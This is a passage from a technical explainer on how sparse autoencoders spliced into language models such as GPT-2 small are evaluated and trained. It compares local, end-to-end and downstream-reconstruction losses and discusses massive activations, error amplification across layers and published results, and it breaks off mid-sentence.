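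Later work supports this explanation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compares SAE errors with a better baseline, the "cov-random mixture", whose random directions account for the covariance of real activations. It scales each error to a range of lengths and measures how the KL divergence grows. For SAEs trained on local error, the curves are close to the baseline's. Much of the excess that Gurnee found therefore seems to come from comparing SAE errors with directions in which activations hardly vary.

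The first attempts at replication gave less consistent results. A reader tested the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, and got a different result at GPT-2's first attention layer, where random perturbations caused a very large KL divergence. That test matched cosine similarity instead of distance and used large perturbations, so it doesn't directly contradict the residual-stream result. But it suggests that the ratio depends on the size of the error and on the site.

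I don't think the better baseline rescues the local error as a measure, however.

It explains why SAE errors are damaging downstream, but an error along a direction that activations use still does two to four times as much damage as an equally long error along a random direction, even though the squared distance is the same for both.

End-to-end SAEs generally have a high squared error but a low KL divergence, according to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. The later blocks tolerate errors in these directions up to a length of around 50, beyond which the KL divergence climbs steeply. The quadratic approximation, under which the KL divergence would grow smoothly with the square of the length, doesn't capture this climb.

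*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moves an activation step by step towards a target and records where the effect on the model suddenly grows. This happens at nearly the same step whether the target is a real activation or its SAE reconstruction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones, is 0.02 between these two cases and 0.45 between real and random targets. With relative instead of absolute step sizes, the values are 0.11 and 0.61. So reconstructions mostly behave like real activations, apart from a small systematic shift. This is compatible with Gurnee's result, because a reconstruction can look like an ordinary activation and still be the wrong one for the passage.

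The errors are structured rather than random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs also reconstruct poorly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Such errors can easily be concentrated in directions that matter either more or less than the average direction.

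### Massive activations and the 99.96% score

Variance explained can also mislead because of its denominator. Language models contain massive activations, very large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early MLPs write them into the residual stream, where they help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how these activations affect SAE scores in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

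In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. Write $w$ for its share of the variance, $U_1$ for the fraction of variance unexplained along it, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ for the fraction unexplained in all other directions. Then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_1 + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_1$ is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}} \approx U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. If the total variance is 1,000 and 999 of it lies along the dominant direction, an SAE can lose a third of the remaining variance and still explain 99.97% of the total. Qwen-2.5-7B was close to this example, with a $w$ of 99.89%. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

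Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call bypass, subtracts the dominant component before the activation enters the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. They trained SAEs with 64 active features both ways and spliced them in at a middle layer. Six of their nine models show the range of results:

| Model | Variance explained | Unexplained outside the dominant direction | Cross-entropy increase | Increase with bypass |
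| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Pythia-70M | 98.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Gemma-2-9B has the lowest variance explained but also the smallest cross-entropy increase. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between total unexplained variance and cross-entropy increase is about −0.1, based on the published figures. Leaving out the dominant direction raises it only to about 0.15. Pythia-70M has the smallest error outside that direction and the second-largest cross-entropy increase. Some of this mismatch is expected because the models differ in how sensitive their later blocks are. But one can infer very little about the damage from the fact that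 an SAE explains 99% of the variance, unless one already knows the model and the layer.

Within each model, the local error predicted the damage better. Bypass lowered both the error outside the dominant direction and the cross-entropy increase in all nine models. The cross-entropy increase fell by 44% in Qwen, but by only 0.6% to 10.6% in the other eight.

The size of the gain in Qwen comes partly from how the standard SAE uses its features on tokens with massive activations. About 63 of the 64 active features on these tokens have directions noticeably aligned with the dominant one, leaving almost none to represent the rest of the activation. These tokens make up 2% of the text but account for two thirds of the reduction in error. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the strength of the dominant component, but it kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstruction when Delisle and Tan reduced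 the SAE to 63 features to compensate.

The inflated percentage doesn't by itself change the ranking of two SAEs on the same activations. Error along the dominant direction made up less than 0.3% of the total squared error. But the ranking can change if a training method neglects that direction. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on whitened activations, which are rescaled to even out the variance between directions. It had 39% less error outside the dominant direction than the standard SAE but 2.4 times the total error.

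These measurements depend heavily on preprocessing. Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs on activations normalised to length 1. For these SAEs, Delisle and Tan find that the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the total unexplained fraction on the original activations, but 1.03 times on the normalised ones. For the Qwen Scope SAEs, the median ratio is 98.8, but it drops to about 1.03 without the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. Weaker evidence comes from a personal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), which reports that growing activation variance can inflate variance explained in larger models while splicing in the reconstruction does more damage.

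### The same error at different depths

An error at an early layer passes through more blocks than one at a late layer, and each block can amplify it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) studied this in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* as part of a framework for certifying SAEs. They wanted to know when a spliced model is close enough to the original to give a meaningful upper bound on the original's loss on new text.

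Their certificate starts from a calibration text. They collect every feature that is among the 64 strongest on some token there, and call this set the pool. On separate text, they then measure the loss $R_{\text{pool}}$ of the spliced model when it can use only features from the pool, the average gap $g$ between the losses of the clean and the spliced model, and the share $\eta$ of passages that need a feature outside the pool. If $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, the original model's loss satisfies

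$$R \le R_{\text{pool}} + g + \Delta\,\eta,$$

plus margins for sampling error that shrink as the test text grows. They smooth the predictions so that $\Delta$ is finite. The certificate counts as informative if it lies below the loss of uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

They spliced existing SAEs into Llama-3-8B at eight layers. The clean model's loss was 5.29 bits, and some of the results were:

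| Splice layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top token as clean model | Spliced loss (bits) | Certificate without sampling margins (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 26.3 |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 19.3 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 12.5 |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 10.7 |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 7.2 |

The certificate is a lenient test. It counts the damage from the splice twice, once in the spliced model's loss and once in the gap, so for most layers it is roughly the clean loss plus twice the damage. With enough test data, layer 20 passes even though the spliced model agrees with the original on the top token only 36% of the time. The certificate also doesn't use the squared error, so computing it still requires running the spliced model.

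Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tried to find out why early layers do so badly, which is more useful for predicting damage than the rest of their work. Either the early layers' reconstructions are worse to begin with, or later blocks amplify errors that start small. They ran the original activation and the reconstruction through a limited number of further blocks, then compared the results using a KL divergence. The divergence after zero or one block reflects reconstruction quality, and its growth over more blocks reflects amplification.

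The damage depended on both the quality of the initial reconstruction and the number of remaining blocks. At layers 4 and 8, the reconstructions were already noticeably inaccurate, and the divergence grew sharply within one or two blocks, eventually exceeding 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20, the divergence started lower but grew over more blocks. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and stayed nearly flat. If only the number of remaining blocks had differed, the divergence just after the splice would have been similar at all layers. However, this measure of reconstruction quality is itself a KL divergence, so the experiment doesn't establish how well squared error would have predicted even the initial damage.

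The numbers for the early layers are also suspiciously bad. At layer 4, the spliced model is barely better than uniform guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest features at evaluation, whether or not the SAE's training had used that rule, and their passages were just 32 tokens long. At layer 16, their splice raised the loss by 5.4 bits. Delisle and Tan's splice at layer 16 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE trained for exactly 64 active features, raised it by 0.13 bits (0.089 nats). The comparison is rough because the text and the SAEs also differ, but a fortyfold gap at the same depth suggests that much of the damage comes from Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's particular SAEs rather than from the layer.

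Depth mattered much less in GPT-2 small, where the certificates for different layers were close together. One therefore can't assume that a given local error always does more harm in earlier layers, so amplification needs to be measured for each model and SAE.

### When the local error does work

The best evidence in favor of the local error comes from Gao and colleagues. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, the mean squared error had a clean power-law relationship with both the KL divergence and the cross-entropy increase. In other words,

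$$\text{KL} \approx c \cdot \text{MSE}^{\beta}$$

for some constants $c$ and $\beta$, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Within such a family of SAEs, the one with the lower local error also does less damage, and one can estimate how much less without running a splice.

The quadratic approximation suggests why. If larger SAEs make the same mixture of errors at a smaller scale, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared error, so $\beta$ is 1. If the mixture changes gradually with SAE size, a power law with a different exponent is still plausible. Larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, which is consistent with a similar mixture of errors, although this finding concerns the size of the errors and not their direction.

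Gao and colleagues' shrinkage test is also evidence that local error predicts downstream damage. Re-optimising the feature strengths of existing ReLU and TopK SAEs noticeably improved both the squared error and the spliced model's cross-entropy, even though the optimisation did not use the language model's predictions.

But the constants depend on the kind of SAE. At an L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions that had the same squared error. Comparing squared error alone would have underestimated their advantage.

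Local error also stopped tracking downstream loss when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active features after training. If an SAE trained with $k$ active features is allowed to use more, its squared error improves for values slightly above $k$, then gets substantially worse. The downstream loss changes less. The extra features presumably add errors in directions that affect the later blocks less, though Gao and colleagues don't test this. In He and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments, by contrast, a higher L0 generally improved the downstream loss more than it improved the explained variance.

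Comparisons between SAE designs give a similar picture. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the following values for five designs with 64 active features, where the KL divergence is on the paper's own scale:

| Design | Normalised squared error | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 |

Large differences between designs point the same way on squared error and KL divergence, but the two best designs rank in opposite order. RouteSAE has about 30% more squared error than TopK but about 24% less KL divergence. Splicing in ScopeSAE lowers the cross-entropy below the clean model's, and the paper attributes this SAE's high KL divergence to that sharpening of the predictions. The sharpening is still an error if the goal is a faithful copy, because the spliced model no longer predicts what the original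 does.

Local error is thus an adequate proxy for choosing among SAEs of different sizes if they have the same language model, layer, preprocessing, training method and L0. It can probably also identify a design that is much worse than the others. It isn't adequate for comparing models or layers, or for choosing between designs whose errors differ by a third. It is least adequate for comparing a local SAE with an end-to-end one, because end-to-end training is meant to change the directions of the errors.

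Local error predicts downstream damage imperfectly, but this is only a minor inconvenience for evaluation, because one can splice the finished SAE into the model and measure the damage on a modest amount of text. During training, the SAE needs a gradient at every step, and a local loss penalizes harmless and damaging errors of the same length equally. To penalize the damaging errors more, the training loss has to include the computation of the later blocks.

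## How is the downstream reconstruction loss defined and trained?

Braun and colleagues make the training loss depend on the model's later blocks by computing it on the spliced pass, where the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. They compare three kinds of SAE that all have a ReLU encoder, decoder directions of length 1 and an L1 penalty, and differ only in how the loss measures the quality of the reconstruction.

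### Three objectives

Let the SAE sit in the residual stream just before block $l$, and write $p$ and $q$ for the next-token probabilities of the clean and the spliced pass. The losses are

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \phi \sum_i z_i,$$

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) + \phi \sum_i z_i,$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) + \phi \sum_i z_i + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert a^{(k)} - \tilde a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

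The local SAE trains on $L_{\text{local}}$, the end-to-end SAE on $L_{\text{e2e}}$, and the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE on $L_{\text{e2e+ds}}$. The last term of $L_{\text{e2e+ds}}$ is the downstream reconstruction loss. As before, $\hat a^{(l)}$ is the reconstruction and $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The other symbols are:

- $L$ is the number of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small.
- $a^{(k)}$ is the residual stream just before block $k$ in the clean pass, and $\tilde a^{(k)}$ is the same vector in the spliced pass.
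- $\phi$ is the weight of the L1 penalty. Braun and colleagues set it to $\lambda/d$, where $d$ is the length of the activation vector (768 here) and $\lambda$ is the number they vary to get sparser or denser SAEs.
- $\beta_l$ is the weight of the downstream term, which they choose separately for each SAE position.

In practice the loss is an average over all token positions in a batch of text.

The sum starts one block after the splice, so $L_{\text{e2e+ds}}$ contains no local error. It ends just before the last block, so only the KL divergence constrains what the last block adds.

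nixgd, in *Upload SAEs*, published the trained SAEs with their configuration files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the files match these limits. For an SAE before block 6, the training compared the residual stream before blocks 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. For an SAE before block 2 it compared nine positions, and for one before block 10 only a single position, the one before block 11.

The divisor, $L - l$, is one more than the number of terms in the sum. Before block 6, for example, the sum has five terms but the divisor is 6. If the five squared distances are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and $\beta = 2.5$, the formula gives $2.5 \times 30/6 = 12.5$, while a true average would give $2.5 \times 30/5 = 15$. Braun and colleagues say in their appendix that $\beta$ is split evenly among the later layers, which suggests dividing by 5. The discrepancy is small except before block 10, where there is one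 term and the divisor is 2. The same formula appears in the first version of the paper, so the conference version didn't introduce the mismatch.

The paper's notation also doesn't specify the direction of the KL divergence. Braun and colleagues put the spliced distribution first and separate the two distributions with a comma. The KL function in the PyTorch library takes its arguments in this order and returns $\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$, so they probably mean that direction. For small errors, the choice hardly matters because both directions have the same quadratic approximation.

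### One training step

A training step needs whole passages of text, because attention in the later blocks mixes positions. In pseudocode, for an SAE before block $l$:

```
for each batch of passages:

    # clean pass, no gradients needed
    run the original model
    store p and the residual stream a[k] for k = l, ..., 11

    # splice
    z     = encode(a[l])
    a_hat = decode(z)            # directions rescaled to length 1

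    # spliced pass, gradients on
    run blocks l, ..., 11 and the unembedding on a_hat
    store q and the residual stream s[k] for k = l+1, ..., 11

    # losses
    output     = KL(p, q)
    sparsity   = lambda / 768 * sum(z)
    downstream = beta * average over k of |a[k] - s[k]|^2
    loss       = kl_weight * output + sparsity + downstream

    # update
    backpropagate loss to the SAE
    change only the SAE's weights
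```

The second pass can start at block $l$, since nothing before the splice changes. Braun and colleagues' library, *e2e-sae*, has a method for each pass. According to its Socket page, `forward_raw` runs the model without SAEs and `forward` runs it with them.

Backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each number in the computation, starting from the loss and going backwards. The later blocks are frozen, meaning that their weights never change, but the gradient still has to pass through them to reach the SAE. Let $A_k$ be the Jacobian from the splice to layer $k$, as before, but evaluated in the spliced pass. The gradient of the downstream term with respect to the reconstruction is then

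$$-\frac{2\beta_l}{L-l} \sum_k A_k^\top \left( a^{(k)} - \tilde a^{(k)} \right).$$

The gradient of the local error with respect to the reconstruction is $-2(a - \hat a)$, so gradient descent moves the reconstruction straight towards the original activation. The gradient of the downstream loss multiplies each difference at a later layer by the transposed Jacobian, which gives that difference's contribution to the gradient at the splice.

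The earlier example has a single later layer with $A = \text{diag}(4,\, 0.5)$. If the downstream term has a total weight of 1, the error $(0.5, 0)$ produces a difference of $(2, 0)$ at the later layer and a push of $2 \times (8, 0)$. The local loss would push with $2 \times (0.5, 0)$, which is 16 times weaker. For the error $(0, 1)$, the downstream push is $2 \times (0, 0.25)$, a quarter of the local one. So training corrects errors much more strongly when the later layer amplifies them than when it dampens them.

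The gradient then passes from the reconstruction into the SAE. The gradient for a decoder direction $d_i$ is proportional to the feature's activation $z_i$, and the gradient for the encoder's row for feature $i$ depends on the dot product of $d_i$ with the gradient at the reconstruction. Features with zero activation at a position receive no gradient from that position.

Gradients also flow between token positions. If attention at "sat" copies from "cat", a difference at "sat" produces a gradient that changes the reconstruction at "cat". Local training normally shuffles activations from different texts, but Karvonen points out that downstream training can't, because of this dependence between positions.

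### Why the model's weights stay frozen

The SAE is supposed to explain the original model, but if the later blocks could change during training, they could adapt to whatever the SAE returned. In the earlier example, the activation is $(10, 1)$ and the later blocks use only the second number. An SAE that swapped the two numbers would be useless in the original model, but trainable blocks could learn to use the first number instead. The KL divergence would then fall to zero without the SAE getting any better.

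Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) also trained end to end, but they trained the model's parameters alongside their codebook features, which resemble an SAE's dictionary. According to Braun and colleagues, they had to do this to reach adequate performance. This is a reasonable way to build a new model that is easier to interpret, but the codebooks then describe the new model rather than the original.

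Some methods train low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weight matrices. Adapters placed before the SAE change the activation that it is meant to describe. Karvonen notes that these adapters can "cheat" by making the SAE's features less sparse, unless the SAE has a fixed number of active features.

However, even with frozen weights, the spliced model can compute its output differently from the original, because the same blocks can behave differently when their input changes.

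### Another route to the same output

Braun and colleagues added the downstream term because an end-to-end SAE might learn a feature that relies on a later-layer transformation that the original model doesn't use, or uses for something else.

A small example shows how this can happen (again leaving out normalisation). Let the residual stream hold three numbers $(u, w, o)$, where only $o$ affects the logits. One later block adds $2u$ to $o$, and the next block adds $4w$ to $o$. On the text in question, $w$ is zero in the clean pass, so the second of these blocks does nothing. Compare a perfect reconstruction with a detour through $w$:

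| | Perfect reconstruction | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE output | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0.5, 0)$ |
| After one block | $(1, 0, 2)$ | $(0, 0.5, 0)$ |
| After two blocks | $(1, 0, 2)$ | $(0, 0.5, 2)$ |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of feature activations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average squared distance after the splice | 0 | 3.25 |

If the dictionary has one direction for $u$ and one for $w$, each output needs only one active feature. The end-to-end loss is lower for the detour because its feature can be half as strong, which reduces the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty therefore favors directions that the later blocks respond to strongly, whether or not the original model uses them on this text. The downstream term penalizes the detour, since the squared distances after the two blocks are 5.25 and 1.25.

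Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that training on these quantities runs into Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it is right to optimise proxies for that performance directly.

This seems a fair defence of the goal, but the detour has a KL divergence of zero and still describes the computation wrongly. A low KL divergence is weaker evidence that an SAE describes the computation correctly if the SAE was trained on it. The same applies to the downstream distances once they are part of the loss, though they are harder to make small with the wrong features because they cover more of the computation.

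### Settings and the balance between the terms

Braun and colleagues placed SAEs before blocks 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. They trained each SAE on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each update used 16 passages, for a total of 25,000 updates. The learning rate rose to 0.0005 over the first 20,000 passages and then decayed to a tenth of that.

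Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and these training settings to get the best results from local SAEs, then reused them for the other two kinds. If anything, this should favour the local SAEs in a comparison.

In the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAEs, they multiplied the KL divergence by 0.5, a factor that the formula above leaves out. The pure end-to-end SAEs had a KL weight of 1. The configuration files that nixgd published show the other coefficients. For the SAEs that Braun and colleagues matched on cross-entropy increase, they were:

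| SAE before block | Later positions compared | $\beta$ | $\lambda$, end-to-end-plus-downstream | $\lambda$, end-to-end | $\lambda$, local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 6 |

Every later layer has the same weight, so a layer with twice the squared distance contributes twice as much to the loss. Braun and colleagues say that a different weighting is probably better, but they didn't explore it. They didn't iterate much on this loss in general, and they suggest trying separate coefficients for each layer or adding the local error back. They don't explain why $\beta$ is fifty times smaller before block 10, but larger squared distances in late layers might be the reason.

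The sparsity coefficients allow a rough estimate, not given in the paper, of how much the downstream term matters. At the end of training, the L1 penalty's push towards zero must roughly balance the push from the rest of the loss. In the end-to-end SAE before block 6, the KL divergence alone balances a $\lambda$ of 3. The end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE halves the weight on the KL divergence, which would then balance about 1.5 of that SAE's $\lambda$ of 50. The downstream term would have to balance the other 97%. The same calculation gives 97.5% before block 2 and 57% before block 10.

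The estimate assumes that the KL divergence affects both kinds of SAE about equally strongly, which is unlikely to be exactly right. But the gradient sizes are consistent with the estimate. Before blocks 2 and 6, the average gradient during training was five to six times as large with the downstream term as without it, while before block 10 it was less than half as large.

The loss for the SAEs before blocks 2 and 6 came mostly from reconstructing later activations, with a small contribution from the KL divergence at the output, even though their name puts "end-to-end" first. The two terms contributed more evenly for the SAE before block 10. Braun and colleagues didn't train any SAE on the downstream term alone, so we don't know how much the KL divergence's small contribution matters.

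### Does leaving out the local error free the SAE?

Braun and colleagues leave out the local error because, they write, this lets the SAE "clear out" some of the non-functional features, which represent parts of the activation that the model doesn't use.

In a residual stream this reason holds only in part. (Braun and colleagues don't make the argument that follows. It combines their formula with the fact that blocks only add to the stream.) As in the earlier example of the reconstruction $(8, 1)$, an error that no later block reacts to still reaches every later layer. It travels along the skip connection, the path by which the stream passes each block unchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is such an error, the downstream term becomes

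$$\beta_l\, \frac{L-l-1}{L-l}\, \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 ,$$

which is the local error with a different coefficient. Before block 6 this coefficient is 2.1, or 2.5 if $\beta$ is split evenly among the five layers. In the local SAE's own loss it is 1.

More generally, suppose that the later blocks respond to an error of size $e$ by adding $r e$ along the same direction. The squared distance is then $(1 + r)^2 e^2$, which is 16 times the local squared error when $r = 3$ and equal to it when $r = 0$. It is zero only when $r = -1$, meaning the blocks erase whatever is in that direction. So the SAE can drop information without increasing this distance if the later blocks would erase that information, but dropping information they ignore still adds the full local error, because $r = 0$ in that case.

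Moving the SAE to the output of an MLP or an attention layer doesn't help, because that output is added to the residual stream and any error in it propagates in the same way. An SAE on the MLP's neurons would be different, since the MLP's second matrix can map an error to zero before it reaches the stream.

But the downstream loss still gives the SAE some freedom, because ignored errors are cheap relative to the other terms. What matters for dropping a feature is the cost of the error compared with the L1 penalty that the SAE saves. For a local SAE, this ratio is proportional to $1/\lambda$. For an ignored error in an end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE, it is proportional to $\beta/\lambda$, if $\beta$ is split evenly. With the coefficients in the table above:

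| SAE before block | Local, $1/\lambda$ | End-to-end-plus-downstream, $\beta/\lambda$ | Ratio of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.029 | 5.8 |

Relative to the sparsity penalty, the penalty on error that does not affect the model's output is five to six times smaller than in a local SAE with a similar cross-entropy increase. A pure end-to-end SAE does not penalize this error. The downstream loss can therefore remove non-functional content, mainly because the heavier sparsity penalty first removes the content whose removal is penalized least, and less because the local error is left out.

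The lengths of the reconstructions fit this account. Because of layer normalisation, the length of the residual vector is close to being an ignored property. Braun and colleagues measured the average length of the reconstruction relative to the original, at all positions after the first:

| SAE before block | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end-plus-downstream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98% | 67% | 74% |
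| 6 | 92% | 31% | 56% |
| 10 | 91% | 15% | 32% |

The length shrinks drastically in the end-to-end SAEs, and the downstream term partly restores it. If the term penalised only errors that affect later blocks, it would probably make less difference to the length.

The effect is clearer at the first position, where activations are extremely long, around 3,000 before block 6. The end-to-end SAE returns a vector with 11% of that length, and the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE returns one with 99%. The shorter vector would be off by about 2,700, and the skip connection would carry a squared error of roughly 7 million to every later layer.

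Braun and colleagues also give an example of the SAE dropping something unimportant. Before block 10, the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE reconstructs the activations' first principal component poorly at every position but the first, with a correlation of about 0.26 between input and output. The local SAE preserves the component faithfully. To check whether the component matters at those later positions, they replaced it with its value from another passage. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any other of the first 30 principal components.

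This example confirms that the loss permits such omissions, but it comes from the layer where the downstream term is weakest, both in absolute terms and relative to the sparsity penalty. We can't infer from it how much the SAEs before blocks 2 and 6 could omit.

Braun and colleagues warn that the downstream terms may encourage the SAE to learn less functionally important features. The skip connection is a concrete reason this could happen. A possible remedy is to compare what each block adds in the clean and spliced passes, instead of comparing the whole stream. Errors that don't change any block's output would then add nothing to the loss. The loss would still penalise the detour through $w$, because one block adds 0 instead of 2 and the next adds 2 instead of 0. None of the three objectives uses this comparison.

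### KL-plus-local training is a different loss

Karvonen describes the method of Braun and colleagues as training with "KL+MSE loss", and gives his own training loss the same name. The two losses measure the squared error in different places. For Braun and colleagues it is the error at later layers, and their configuration files set the weight of the local error to zero. For Karvonen it is the local error:

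$$L = \tfrac12 \left( \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL} \right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL}} .$$

He recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch, adding a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the local error is 20 and the KL divergence is 0.05, then $\alpha$ is 400 and each term contributes 10. The total always equals the local error, so sparsity penalties tuned for local training keep roughly the right strength. Backpropagation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant, because otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out and have no effect.

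This also avoids choosing $\beta$ by hand. Karvonen found that the ratio between squared error and KL divergence varied from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. A fixed coefficient that works at one site could therefore be badly wrong at another. Braun and colleagues, for example, used very different values of $\beta$ before blocks 6 and 10.

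Karvonen combines the two terms for much the same reason as they do. Training on the KL divergence alone tends to make the reconstruction worse, because several paths through the model can lead to similar outputs. Adding the local error keeps the reconstruction close to the original activation, so the later blocks compute much the same things as before rather than reaching a similar output by a different path.

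When later blocks don't respond to an error, the skip connection carries it forward unchanged, so the local and downstream squared errors are equivalent up to a coefficient. The local error gives no extra weight to errors that later blocks amplify and no less to errors they erase, whereas the downstream reconstruction loss penalises the amplified errors more and the erased ones less. KL-plus-local training can make this distinction only through the KL divergence, and only when the error affects the output. Results from Karvonen's method are therefore evidence about adding an output term to local training, but they don't show what comparing later activations contributes.

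## Does this training preserve the model's outputs and its intermediate computation?

The main evidence comes from Braun and colleagues, who spliced each of their trained SAEs into GPT-2 small and measured how much the cross-entropy increased on 500 separately drawn passages. Without an SAE, the model's cross-entropy on those passages is 3.139.

### Fewer active features for the same loss

For a fair comparison, Braun and colleagues trained each kind of SAE at many sparsity settings and picked out sets that roughly agree on either L0 or the loss. Each cell gives L0 first and the cross-entropy increase second:

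| Before block | Matched on | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end-plus-downstream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | loss | 73.5 / 0.016 | 33.4 / 0.020 | 36.2 / 0.015 |
| 6 | loss | 69.4 / 0.144 | 27.5 / 0.145 | 36.8 / 0.124 |
| 10 | loss | 162.7 / 0.122 | 62.3 / 0.131 | 70.2 / 0.144 |
| 2 | L0 | 18.4 / 0.101 | 18.6 / 0.043 | 17.9 / 0.039 |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8 / 0.228 | 39.7 / 0.099 | 36.8 / 0.124 |
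| 10 | L0 | 74.9 / 0.202 | 62.3 / 0.131 | 70.2 / 0.144 |

(For the second row, another table in the same paper has losses that differ by 0.001.)

Before block 6, the local SAE needs 69.4 active features per token to keep the loss increase about as low as the end-to-end SAE does with 27.5. The end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE uses 36.8, slightly more than half of 69.4, but its loss increase of 0.124 is also smaller than the other two. Extending the line between the two local SAEs in the table suggests that a local SAE would need at least 76 features to match that loss increase, which agrees with the paper's claim that local SAEs need more than twice as many.

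When the SAEs are instead compared at roughly equal L0, the local SAE's loss increase of 0.228 corresponds to a 20% fall in the probability of the actual next token (in the geometric mean). The fall is 9% for the end-to-end SAE and 12% with the downstream term. Before block 6, at L0 values from 50 to 300, the loss increase from each kind of end-to-end training is less than 45% of the local SAE's. The advantage is smaller before block 10, where the two increases are 65% and 71% of the local SAE's.

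Braun and colleagues say that the two kinds of end-to-end SAE perform equally well, which is roughly right. Before block 2, the SAE with the downstream term is slightly better. Before block 6, it increases the loss by 0.124 at an L0 of 36.8, while interpolating between two pure end-to-end SAEs gives an increase of about 0.11 at the same L0. Before block 10, the pure end-to-end SAE is better on both loss increase and L0. The downstream term therefore seems to make the outputs slightly worse at two of the three sites, though the difference could also come from tuning.

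The advantage over local training is too large to dismiss in this way. Results barely changed across random seeds, although the paper doesn't test whether the differences between methods are statistically significant. Neither enlarging the dictionary to 76,800 features nor training on twice as much text noticeably improved the local SAE.

But the local baseline is an SAE with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, and the TopK results of Gao and colleagues showed that this is no longer a strong design. A local SAE with a better encoder might therefore achieve some of the gains that end-to-end training shows over this baseline.

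Braun and colleagues repeated the comparison on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model that writes short, simple stories. They placed the SAEs before the fifth of its eight blocks. End-to-end SAEs again clearly needed fewer active features for the same loss. But most of these runs were local or purely end-to-end, so they add little evidence about the downstream term.

### Do the later activations stay close?

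The end-to-end SAE preserves the model's outputs, but the intermediate activations are far from the originals. Among the three SAEs inserted before block 6 that increase the model's loss by similar amounts, it has a much larger squared error than the local SAE at every later layer. The SAE trained with the downstream term has almost the same errors as the local SAE at those layers. Its error at the splice is still larger than the local SAE's, as expected, because its training loss has no term there. The results before blocks 2 and 10 follow the same pattern.

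The end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE has the same errors as the local SAE, but these aren't necessarily small, since the local SAE raises the cross-entropy by 0.144. The more impressive result is that the end-to-end-plus-downstream SAE matches the local SAE with about half as many active features.

A large squared error can also come from length alone. As the previous section described, the end-to-end SAE before block 6 returns vectors with 31% of the original length on average, and the downstream term raises this to 56%. If a reconstruction points in exactly the right direction but has a fraction $s$ of the right length, its squared error is

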